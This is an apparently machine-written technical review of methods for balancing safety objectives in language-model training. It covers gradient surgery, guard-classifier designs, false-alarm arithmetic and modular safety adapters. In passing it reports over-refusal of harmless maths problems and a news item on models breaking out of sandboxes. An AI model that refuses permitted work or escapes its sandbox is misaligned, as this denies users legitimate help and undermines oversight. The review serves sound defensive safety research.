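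The final error rates are stronger evidence. On CelebA, PCGrad's average error was 8.64%, compared with 8.33% for ordinary joint training. Shi and colleagues did better by training the network for a while and counting the conflicting pairs of tasks in each layer. They then gave tasks their own copies of the layers with the highest counts and trained the new network from scratch. This lowered the error to 8.22% with ordinary joint training and 8.36% with PCGrad, but made the network 57% larger. On the images that combine a digit with an item of clothing, the network grew by less than 2%, and PCGrad's accuracy rose from 97.37% to 98.30% on one task and from 88.68% to 89.77% on the other.

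A chat model could not use this method directly, because it would have to identify which harm a request involves before choosing a copy of the layer.

### What fixed weights can miss

The first of two good replies to the case for fixed weights is that such weights can't reach every useful trade-off. Xin and colleagues point out that fixed weights are sufficient if the losses are convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, but neural network losses are not.

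Suppose training could produce three models:

| Model | Fraud loss | Self-harm loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Model C is a sensible compromise, and neither A nor B is better on both harms. But no weighted sum would select it. With equal weights, A and B both score 0.5 and C scores 0.55, which is worse. With unequal weights, either A or B scores better still. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work by Hu and colleagues (2023) on this limitation. It isn't clear that gradient surgery solves the problem in practice, since MGDA and PCGrad aren't designed to find C either.

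The second reply is that finding good weights takes a lot of compute. Trying three weights for each of 14 harm categories would mean testing almost five million combinations, and Xin and colleagues concede that their grid search takes too much compute for general use. If one run with surgery came close to the results of the best weights, it could be worth several times the compute of an ordinary run. Another option is to adjust the sampling automatically. *PiKE* did this successfully in pretraining, where conflicts were rare and surgery had little to remove.

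### Protecting safety from a customer's data

Some companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient surgery to protect the model when the customer's task conflicts with safety in general.

When the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SafeGrad uses projection to remove the conflicting part of the customer's gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. It then adds the two gradients. For the main tests, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to label as positive or negative, with 100 trusted safety examples for the defences that use them. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, by the share of harmful examples in the customer's data.

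| Method | 5% harmful data | 25% harmful data | Average accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| Adding a safety prompt after training | 3.7 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | **4.2** | 93.7 |

Part of SafeGrad's improvement comes from its loss function. SafeGrad replaces the usual refusal training with a loss that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original model's on harmful prompts. When 20% of the data were harmful, mixing in safety examples alone left 32.7% of answers unsafe, surgery with an ordinary refusal loss left 11.7%, and surgery with the new loss left 4.4%. With only ten safety examples, surgery left 31.5% of answers unsafe with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the new one.

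Even the drop from 32.7% to 11.7% may not come from the projection. With 100 safety examples and 1,000 customer examples, only about one in eleven of the mixed examples concerns safety, whereas SafeGrad adds a full batch of safety examples at every step. The main comparisons don't include a version of SafeGrad that adds the two gradients without the projection, which would separate the effect of the projection from that of the extra safety examples.

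The projection could still have an advantage when the safety gradient is much shorter than the customer's gradient. The measured conflict was mild. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 for clean data, −0.05 for data that were 25% harmful and −0.16 for entirely harmful data. At −0.05, adding the gradients would raise the safety loss only if the customer's gradient were more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. That can happen because a model that is already safe has a very short safety gradient. A fixed weight on the safety loss may then be too small, but the projection still works because it depends only on the safety gradient's direction.

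SafeGrad's protection required 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, or twice as much when SafeGrad used the ordinary refusal loss.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Li and colleagues applied a version of MGDA to preference training, where the conflict was between helpfulness and harmlessness. Ordinary MGDA improves both objectives by the same amount at each step, even if one of them is already close to its best. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by a power of its own length:

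$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}$$

Progress on each objective is then proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$, so the objective with the longer gradient improves faster. In the worked example with $p = 1$, loss 1 would fall by 0.2η and loss 2 by 0.6η. To save memory, Li and colleagues computed the gradients for the last layer only.

The same reward and cost models were used to train Mistral-7B and to score its answers. Higher scores are better in both columns.

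| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Adaptive weights on the rewards | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |

GAPO beat both MGDA and the adaptive weights on each objective. GPT-4o, judging answers to separate prompts, also rated it highly on both.

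Li and colleagues also made a more direct comparison with fixed weights. They trained models with four weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, once by weighting the rewards and once by weighting gradients scaled to equal length. Scaling the gradients generally did better at the two balanced settings, while weighting the rewards did slightly better at the two lopsided ones. This is some of the best evidence that changing gradients can improve on a weighted sum in a language model, but it covers only one model and four settings. The version they tested also doesn't involve checking whether the gradients conflict, so its advantage must come from correcting their lengths.

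### Safety against general ability

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used projection to stop safety training from damaging a model's general abilities. Their method, OGPSA, computes one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples of truthful ones. It turns these into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes both directions from the safety gradient:

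$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$$

Unlike PCGrad, it removes these components even when they would have helped. The resulting direction improves safety faster than any other that leaves the two reference losses unchanged to first order. Abilities that the reference examples don't cover could still change.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 safety examples, first by copying safe answers and then with DPO. They compared OGPSA with ordinary training and with training that also mixed in 10,000 general examples. The table shows results for five of their ten tests.

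| Training | WildChat (safety) | StrongREJECT (safety) | SimpleQA (facts) | IFEval (instructions) | AdvGLUE (robustness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 15.8 | 56.6 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Safety data only | 59.4 | 99.9 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| With general data mixed in | 17.6 | 75.7 | 4.1 | 59.2 | 44.7 |
| OGPSA | 45.8 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |

OGPSA kept nearly as much general ability as data mixing did, with much better safety. But data mixing is a weighted sum of the objectives, and the comparison includes only one weighting. A smaller share of general data might have preserved more safety.

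The headline average gain is less reliable than these scores. Sun and colleagues report that the average gain over the starting model rose from 19.74% with ordinary training to 32.98% with OGPSA. This figure averages the relative change on each test, so SimpleQA, where the model began at 1.9%, heavily influences it. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training would lead by 31.4% to 28.6%. A simple average of the ten scores still favours OGPSA, by 60.8 to 57.7. Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual scores alongside the average.

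The method depends on up-to-date and relevant reference gradients. In DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, recomputing the gradients every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35%. Never recomputing them gave 1.50%, about the same as without projection. Using only the helpfulness direction gave 1.94%, while using only the truthfulness direction gave 3.17%.

In the same experiment, projection raised the StrongREJECT safety score from 63.6 to 72.6. Removing conflict can't easily explain this, because to first order a projected safety gradient improves safety more slowly. Projection may partly prevent overfitting, as Kurin and colleagues suggest for other kinds of surgery. The corresponding Llama score fell from 97.7 to 85.9, so the improvement isn't general.

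OGPSA took less training time than mixing. When the models learned by copying safe answers, ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA 2 hours 56 minutes and mixing 4 hours 5 minutes.

### Choosing which parts to train

Conflict between safety and general ability may also be concentrated in a few parts of a model. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, examined *attention heads*, the units in each layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. They gave each head a conflict score:

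$$C = \frac{1 - \cos(g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{general}})}{2} \times e^{\,r_{\text{general}} - r_{\text{safe}}}$$

The first factor is larger when the two gradients oppose each other more. In the second factor, $r_{\text{general}}$ ranks the head from 0 to 1 by how much switching it off changes general ability, and $r_{\text{safe}}$ does the same for refusals. A head scores high if its gradients conflict and it matters more for general ability than for safety.

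Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned either all the heads or a quarter of them, much as Meng and colleagues froze selected neurons. Each cell shows average general ability, then average safety, over three training runs.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
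| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

PCGrad worked well on Llama, preserving 23 points of general ability while losing less than one point of safety. On the other two models it preserved general ability but lost 12 to 14 points of safety. A lower weight on safety might have had the same effect. PCGrad also had an advantage over ordinary training because it used 500 general-knowledge questions to compute the second gradient. Ordinary training on a mixture that included those questions would have been a fairer baseline.

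Much of the loss in general ability was in maths. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 87.4% to 20.8% when Cai and colleagues trained all the heads. With PCGrad, the score was 71.0%. Some of the failures were refusals of harmless maths problems, so the conflict includes over-refusal.

The conflict score clearly identifies heads that are risky to train. But training a random quarter of the heads, without measuring conflict, gave most of the benefit on Llama and Qwen, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from changing fewer parameters. Adding PCGrad to the lowest-conflict quarter raised general ability by another 0.9 to 4.0 points and changed safety by −3.0 to +0.2 points.

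### Surgery between harm categories

All four safety studies pool harmful requests into a single safety objective, so none of them applies gradient surgery between harm categories. The simple refusal classifier from earlier shows what such surgery might do. When fraud requests called for refusal and self-harm requests for a supportive reply, the two gradients had a dot product of −0.2. If the representations have length 1, each gradient has a squared length of 0.25. The table shows the effect of one step.

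| Training | Change in fraud loss | Change in self-harm loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% fraud examples | −0.205η | **+0.155η** |
| 90% fraud examples, with PCGrad | −0.081η | −0.009η |
| Equal numbers of examples | −0.025η | −0.025η |

PCGrad stops the damage to the self-harm objective, but equal sampling helps that objective more and needs only one gradient. PCGrad in effect changes the weights from 90:10 to about 54:46 and takes a step 1.8 times as long. A developer who knew that the two categories conflicted could do the same by changing the sampling and raising the learning rate. Gradient surgery would be more useful with many categories, because it changes only the gradients that conflict, and developers don't have to know in advance which ones those are.

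Gradient surgery would have trouble with rare categories. Only 0.9% of the training prompts that Kumar and colleagues used concerned child sexual abuse, so a random batch of 64 would contain fewer than one on average. The category would often have no gradient, and when it did, PCGrad would adjust the other gradients to fit a single example. Developers could include examples of every category in each batch, but this would itself change how much weight each category gets in training. A fair test would therefore train the weighted-sum baseline on the same batches, tune its learning rate separately, and report the results for each harm category.

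## Should one classifier flag every kind of harm?

One classifier is probably enough for most harms, as long as it scores each harm separately. Separate classifiers make more sense when a developer wants to tighten or lift the safeguards for one domain, such as biology, without changing the others. The evidence for this is indirect, because no published study seems to compare the two designs on the same data. Most studies of guard models measure the conflict between catching harm and wrongly flagging harmless content, not conflict between two harms.

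### Four designs

Whether a guard model's categories can interfere depends on what they share.

| Design | What the categories share | How to add a category |
|---|---|---|
| One safe-or-unsafe output | Everything, including the threshold | Retrain the model |
| One network with an output per category | Everything except the final layer | Add an output and retrain |
| One model that reads a policy and answers a question about it | All the parameters | Write a new rule |
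| A separate classifier for each harm | No trained parameters | Train another classifier |

The first design is the simplest, but it can't apply a stricter threshold to weapons than to fraud. The second can, because it scores each category separately. The third needs no retraining when the policy changes, but it may apply an unfamiliar rule badly. The fourth prevents gradient conflict between harms, but it needs more computation and can't benefit from positive transfer.

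### How false alarms add up

Even separate classifiers can get in each other's way, because each one adds false alarms. Suppose a system has 14 detectors, blocks an input if any of them flags it, and each detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless inputs. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless inputs blocked is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{14} \approx 0.068$$

or 6.8%. If all the detectors make mistakes on the same inputs, the total stays at 0.5%. Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between, since a violent crime novel might set off several at once.

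The difference matters because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful and the system catches 800 of them (80%). With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it also flags 495 harmless requests, so 62% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 6.8%, it flags about 6,700 harmless requests, and only 11% of its flags are correct.

A developer could raise the thresholds to compensate, but stricter thresholds miss more harm. To keep the total at 0.5% with 14 independent detectors, each could wrongly flag only 0.036% of harmless inputs. Even detectors that share no parameters can therefore interfere through the shared limit on false alarms, so adding a fraud detector could make the system worse at catching weapons requests.

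### When missing labels look like conflict

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of the second kind, which the company Reflection released in November 2026. Iris gives a request or response 14 scores between 0 and 1 in a single pass. The scores are independent, so one request can score highly for both fraud and illegal activities.

Training such a network is difficult when categories overlap. A request for help selling fake concert tickets might have the label "fraud" but not "illegal activities", even though both apply. If training treats every missing label as a "no", the network learns that the request doesn't involve illegal activities.

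This creates false conflict. Take two nearly identical requests with representations of length 1, one labelled as illegal activity and the other only as fraud. In the simple classifier used earlier, the gradient for one example is $(p - y)\,x$, where $p$ is now the score for illegal activities. The dot product of the two gradients is

$$(p - 1)(p - 0) = -p(1 - p)$$

which is −0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. The policy treats the two requests in the same way, so the conflict comes entirely from the missing label. More training won't remove it. If only 30% of such requests have the illegal-activities label, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss them all. The misleading gradients also change the layers that the other categories use.

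Ovalle and colleagues avoid most of this by ignoring labels they can't trust. A safe record counts as a "no" in all 14 categories, but a harmful record counts as a "no" in at most one, which must be unrelated to the harm. The harmful record has no effect on the other unlabelled categories. For example, the fake-ticket request might count as a "no" for biological weapons but would not affect the illegal-activities score. Each category can have only as many negatives from harmful records as it has positive examples, so these negatives don't swamp rare categories.

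Some negatives from harmful records are still useful. Without them, each output could achieve a low loss by detecting harm in general instead of its own category.

Ovalle and colleagues tested Iris on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests, with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the safe ones. Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.1% for the next best model. The table shows the percentage caught in seven of the 14 categories. The second column counts a request as caught if any of Iris's scores passed the threshold, and the third counts it only if the score for the right category passed.

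| Category | Any category's score | Right category's score | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 81.5 | 81.5 | 62.3 |
| Chemical weapons | 61.1 | 59.2 | 65.6 |
| Fraud | 87.5 | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Illegal activities | 76.4 | 66.4 | 78.2 |
| Privacy | 86.6 | 86.6 | 81.2 |
| Self-harm | 75.3 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Sexual content | 86.5 | 74.0 | 81.2 |

The second and third columns differ most for illegal activities and sexual content, which overlap with fraud and sex crimes. Combining the scores therefore catches some requests that the correct category's score misses. But close agreement between the columns doesn't prove that the scores are specific to their categories, because the columns would also match perfectly if every output detected harm in general. A better check would be to measure how often the biological-weapons score passes the threshold on fraud requests.

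Iris did worst on chemical weapons. Interference could be the cause, but so could poor data or using one threshold for every category. The benchmark uses Reflection's own policy, which probably favours Iris. Ovalle and colleagues compare Iris only with other developers' models. We can't tell how much the labelling method helped without comparing Iris to a version that treats missing labels as "no".

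At its default threshold of 0.5, Iris flagged 11.6% of the safe requests. If the 14 scores had equal error rates and their errors were independent, each would wrongly flag about 0.9%. Iris may flag a smaller share of safe requests in ordinary use, because this test deliberately included borderline ones.

### Checking one rule at a time

*SingGuard* (2026), which Ant Group published in June, describes a guard model that reads its policy as plain text, so an operator can add a rule about financial advice, for example, without retraining the model. In practice, its developers found that checking content against each category's rules separately was "more reliable" than checking all the categories in one prompt, because unrelated rules interfered with the decision. They give no accuracy figures with this claim. This interference between categories occurs when the model reads the rules, not during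 training.

Checking rules separately is slow because the model has to process the same content again for every rule. SingGuard avoids this by putting the content first, followed by a separate branch for each rule and its answer. An *attention mask*, which determines which earlier tokens each token can draw on, keeps the branches apart:

$$M[j,k] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is in the content} \\ 1 & \text{if } j \text{ and } k \text{ are in the same branch and } k \le j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

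Token $j$ can attend to token $k$ only if $M[j,k] = 1$. The fraud branch can therefore use the content and the fraud rule, but not the self-harm rule or the self-harm answer. Token positions in each branch are numbered as if the branch came straight after the content, so the order of the rules makes no difference.

If the content is 1,000 tokens long and there are 30 rules of 50 tokens each, separate checks would process 31,500 tokens, while the masked version would process 2,500. In a test with 30 rules, a 2-billion-parameter SingGuard model ran more than five times as fast with the mask as with separate checks.

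The mask can't undo interference from training, since all the rules still use the same parameters. It also doesn't stop false alarms from adding up. Thirty independent checks that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless inputs would together wrongly flag about 14% of them.

The more general weakness of this design is that the model may not follow its rules. On tests where the rules changed, SingGuard averaged 74.2% accuracy, against 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. SingGuard still got many decisions wrong.

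### Turning every harm into the same question

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, use one 3-billion-parameter model for many moderation tasks by turning each task into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The score compares the model's raw outputs for the two answers:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

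This doesn't contradict SingGuard's finding, because both SingGuard and Shieldstral can consider one rule at a time, even though each uses the same parameters across harms.

The training data for Shieldstral pair the same harmful text with different questions. A text about arson might have the answer "yes" for violence and "no" for kidnapping, so the model has to do more than detect harm in general. Here too, some "no" answers could be wrong, because a public dataset may not label every harm in a text. Calvi and colleagues used another language model to check the labels and removed examples where it disagreed. They also had a language model rewrite safe texts to contain one harm but not a closely related one, so the intended answer to both questions was known.

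Adding these rewritten texts slightly reduced performance elsewhere. In the table, *precision* is the share of flags that are correct, *recall* is the share of violations that the model flags, and *F1* is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. Aegis v2 is a public safety benchmark, and the new categories come from a separate list that Calvi and colleagues wrote for testing.

| Training | Aegis v2, F1 | New categories, precision | New categories, recall | New categories, F1 |
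|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 88.5 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Public data and rewritten texts | 87.1 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Merged model | 88.0 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The rewritten texts greatly improved results on the new categories but lowered F1 on Aegis v2 by 1.4 points. Merging the parameters of both models with a small contribution from a general chat model recovered most of that drop. The merged model was also much less likely to answer "yes" to the wrong question.

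This interference is between two sources of data, not between two harms. Chance or the training method could also explain part of the loss, since training all the parameters instead of a small added set gave 87.8 on Aegis v2 with the same data. Still, the result shows why developers need to test a guard model on its old categories whenever they add new data.

### Letting any category raise the alarm

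In *GLiGuard* (May 2026), Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues put even more tasks into a much smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters. In one pass, GLiGuard judges whether a prompt or response is safe, detects refusals, and identifies 14 kinds of harm and 11 ways of getting around a model's safeguards (*jailbreaks*). Its input includes the names of the tasks and labels.

GLiGuard lets every label draw on every other label, which is the opposite of what SingGuard's mask does. It still reached an average F1 of 87.7 on five prompt benchmarks, against 89.4 for the best of six larger models. Perhaps mixing labels does less damage in GLiGuard because it was trained on the same labels, whereas SingGuard has to follow rules it may never have seen. Testing GLiGuard with its labels isolated would show whether mixing them lowers its F1.

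Zaratiana and colleagues also tested whether the harm and jailbreak outputs should be able to override a "safe" verdict. The table shows F1 on each prompt benchmark.

| What can flag a prompt | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety output only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
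| Safety or jailbreak | 70.3 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

Zaratiana and colleagues chose "safety or harm" because it has the highest average. But SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench have no harmless prompts, so false alarms can't lower their scores. On the other three benchmarks, the average falls from 82.0 with the safety output alone to 80.6 with the harm output added, and to 79.6 with all three. The extra outputs catch more harm, but much of this drop doesn't show in the overall average. All four rows use the same jointly trained model, so the differences come from how the outputs combine, not from interference during training.

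### Does joint training itself help?

The closest thing to a test of joint training is *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Singapore's government technology agency. The researchers trained a small classifier with six category outputs and a separate safe-or-unsafe output. They found that adding the safe-or-unsafe output consistently improved overall F1, but they don't say by how much. The gain might come from positive transfer or from having an output trained directly on the final decision. The two kinds of output disagreed on about 4% of examples.

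The source of the data mattered more. Tan and colleagues dropped some public English datasets because adding them lowered F1 by as much as 30%. This is strong negative transfer, but it probably comes from differences in labels and writing style between datasets, not from conflict between harms.

Another way to avoid interference is to freeze the shared network and train only a separate output for each domain. The outputs share no trainable parameters, so training one can't change another. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses this design, and its developers later added an output for general content safety to the same frozen network. But the frozen network can't learn new features for a harm it represents badly.

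This disadvantage may be small for some tasks. LionGuard 2 uses frozen features from an OpenAI model. In a pilot test, this design reached an F1 of 82.9, compared with 82.1 for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. It trained in one minute on a CPU, while Llama Guard took 16 hours on a GPU. On a second test, of Singapore English, the fine-tuned model scored higher, 89.8 to 85.8. The two systems use different underlying models, so these results don't isolate the effect of freezing.

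Even when the network is frozen, the categories aren't completely independent if they share other trained parts. *PGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba with 29 risk categories, reads the internal activity of a frozen chat model and has a separate classifier for each group of tasks. But the classifiers share the trained component that selects and combines this activity. Within each group, raising one category's probability leaves less for the others, as with refusal tokens.

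A direct test would compare a network like Iris with 14 single-category versions of it, at the same total false-alarm rate. Otherwise, the separate classifiers could appear to catch more harm only because they flag more content overall.

### How developers guard deployed models

Developers of the most capable models already use separate safeguards for some domains. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using a model's outputs to train a competitor). If one of them flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a false alarm is less disruptive for the user than a refusal would be. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data.

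This arrangement lets Anthropic give different users different safeguards without retraining the main model. Claude Mythos 5, which is for approved security organisations, is the same model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. A single network could also allow this if it gave a separate score for each domain, but not if its only output was safe or unsafe.

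Anthropic has since changed individual safeguards. By 1 July it had added a classifier that blocked a particular jailbreak in over 99% of cases, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but still blocked dual-use work such as virology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

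The newest versions keep the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks were false alarms that better classifiers could avoid.

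## Do separate safety modules scale better than joint training?

Developers can split up the safety training of the chat model itself, not just the classifiers around it. *Modular safety training* gives each harm category its own part, which a developer can add, change or remove without retraining the others. This should prevent some interference, because objectives that share no trainable parameters can't have conflicting gradients. Deniz and colleagues call for modular designs in *aiXamine*, but they studied only finished models, so they couldn't test the idea.

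Separate safety modules look easier to extend than a jointly trained model, but there is little evidence that they make a model safer. None of the papers below compares harm-specific modules with one equally large module trained on the same safe examples. Two of the papers measure conflict between harms directly, but only in steering, which involves no training.

### Six adapters and a router

An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the base model stays fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

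$$W = W_0 + AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that contain far fewer numbers than $W_0$.

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, trained six adapters for each of two Granite models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Five adapters each cover one harm (profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour or violence), and the sixth covers harm in general. The adapters correct harmful answers instead of refusing harmful requests. The base model first writes an answer. A *router* then chooses an adapter by picking the most likely harm, and that adapter rewrites the answer. If the router finds no harm, the user gets the original answer.

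Campbell and colleagues tried three training set-ups. In one, they trained the adapters first and kept them fixed while training the router. In another, they trained the adapters first but let them keep changing alongside the router. In the last, they trained everything together from the start. All three routed about equally well, with an F1 above 80% on three datasets. This is unsurprising, because the total loss is the sum of two parts that depend on different weights:

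$$L(\omega, \theta) = r(\omega) + q(\theta)$$

Here $r$ is the routing loss, $q$ is the correction loss, $\omega$ is the router's weights and $\theta$ is the adapters' weights. A guard model supplied the correct category for each answer, so the F1 measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

Campbell and colleagues tested the corrections by having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compare each corrected answer with the original. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the model chose the corrected answer, averaged over the six harms.

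| Method | SafeRLHF, 2B | SafeRLHF, 8B | HarmfulQA, 2B | HarmfulQA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite with no adapter | 98.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Each adapter on its own harm | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| Router with fixed adapters | 91.3 | 87.8 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Router with adapters that keep training | 78.0 | 83.8 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| Everything trained together | 84.8 | 81.8 | 98.5 | 99.2 |

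Adding the router to fixed adapters lowered the score by 7 to 11 points on SafeRLHF and by about 2 on HarmfulQA. Routing errors are the likely cause, because the adapters didn't change. The drops on SafeRLHF were smaller when scored with a second judge model, at 3.2 and 4.5 points.

Letting the adapters keep training made the corrections worse on SafeRLHF, even though the router was about as accurate. This may be because each example trains whichever adapter the router picks, so a misrouted example would train an adapter on the wrong harm.

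The first row is a bigger problem for the modular design, because Granite corrected harmful answers just as well without an adapter when the researchers asked it to. Improving on an answer that is already harmful is too easy a test to show any benefit from specialisation. Campbell and colleagues also didn't train a single adapter on all six harms, so their results can't show whether separating the harms prevented interference.

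The system also handles only one harm at a time. If an answer is both prejudiced and violent, the router can select only one adapter, which may leave the other problem in place. Campbell and colleagues leave combining adapters to future work.

### How accurate must the router be?

Good specialists can still lose to a joint model if the router makes too many mistakes. Suppose that each specialist fixes 95% of harmful answers when the router chooses correctly and 40% when it doesn't, while a joint model fixes 88% without a router. If the router is right a fraction $r$ of the time, the modules fix

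$$F(r) = 0.95r + 0.40(1 - r)$$

With a router that is right 80% of the time, the modules fix 84%, which is worse than the joint model. They break even when

$$r = \frac{0.88 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} \approx 0.87$$

Adding categories could make routing harder. Suppose the router confuses a harm with each of the other categories 1% of the time. With six categories, it is right 95% of the time, and the modules fix 92%. With 14 categories, it is right 87% of the time, and the modules fix slightly less than the joint model's 88%. Separate modules can therefore interfere through the router even if they share no weights. The joint model's 88% might also fall as categories are added.

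The result also depends on how much damage a routing mistake does. If the harms are similar enough for the wrong specialist to fix 75% of answers, the router needs to be right only 65% of the time. But similar harms are also the easiest to train together, so the joint model would probably improve too. Specialists are most useful for harms that need very different responses, and routing mistakes also do the most damage for those harms.

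### One expert for each harm

Some language models contain many sub-networks, called *experts*, and use only a few of them for each token. SafeMoE, the system from *Dialectics of Alignment*, uses adapters as experts and gives each one a different kind of harm. Unusually, its developers train the experts on unsafe answers. They then keep the experts fixed and train a router on 800 safe, informative answers, 200 for each of four harms. At every layer, the router picks two experts for each token and adds their outputs to the layer's usual output:

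$$h = Wx + \sum_{i \in R} w_i B_i A_i x$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $R$ is the pair of chosen experts, and $w_i$ is the weight the router gives to expert $i$. The developers hope the model can use the experts' detailed knowledge of harmful subjects to write answers that are informative but safe.

The base model, Mistral-7B without safety training, answered safely 17.4% of the time on average across 19 harm categories. The average rose to 86.5% with four experts, 90.1% with ten and 90.8% with 18. The router learned from the same 800 safe answers each time.

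The system could handle a harm without an expert trained for it. With four experts, it averaged 87.3% safe answers on the 15 categories without an expert and 83.5% on the four that had one. Adding experts for other harms also seemed to help those four. For example, safe answers on drugs and weapons rose from 73.5% with four experts to 85.3% with 18. Only three of the 19 categories got worse, and the largest drop was 3.7 points, for copyright. This looks more like positive transfer than interference, although the extra experts also gave the system more capacity.

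Several control experiments come closer to comparing modular and joint training. The table shows averages for the four harms with safe training examples. A judge model rated, on a scale of 1 to 10, how informative the safe answers were.

| Training | Safe answers (%) | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 5.4 |
| One adapter, 800 safe answers | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Four experts and a router, 800 safe answers | 73.1 | 7.6 |
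| All the model's weights, 8,000 safe answers | 74.0 | 6.5 |
| Four experts on 8,000 safe answers, router on 800 | 88.2 | 8.2 |
| SafeMoE: four experts on unsafe answers, router on 800 safe ones | 83.5 | 7.5 |
| Four random adapters, router on 800 safe answers | 80.5 | 1.1 |

With the same safe answers, the four experts beat joint training by 56 points in the smaller comparison and 14 in the larger one. But neither comparison is fair. In the smaller one, the four experts have about four times as many added weights as the single jointly trained adapter. In the larger one, joint training changes every weight in the model, so the two approaches differ in training method as well as in the number of weights trained.

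The joint baselines also look unusually weak. The single adapter scored below 2 for informativeness, meaning its answers were mostly irrelevant, which suggests that the training failed for reasons unrelated to interference. Del Pinal and colleagues got good results from training the same base model on a mix of harms with only 500 safety examples, though they first taught the model to follow instructions and used a different test.

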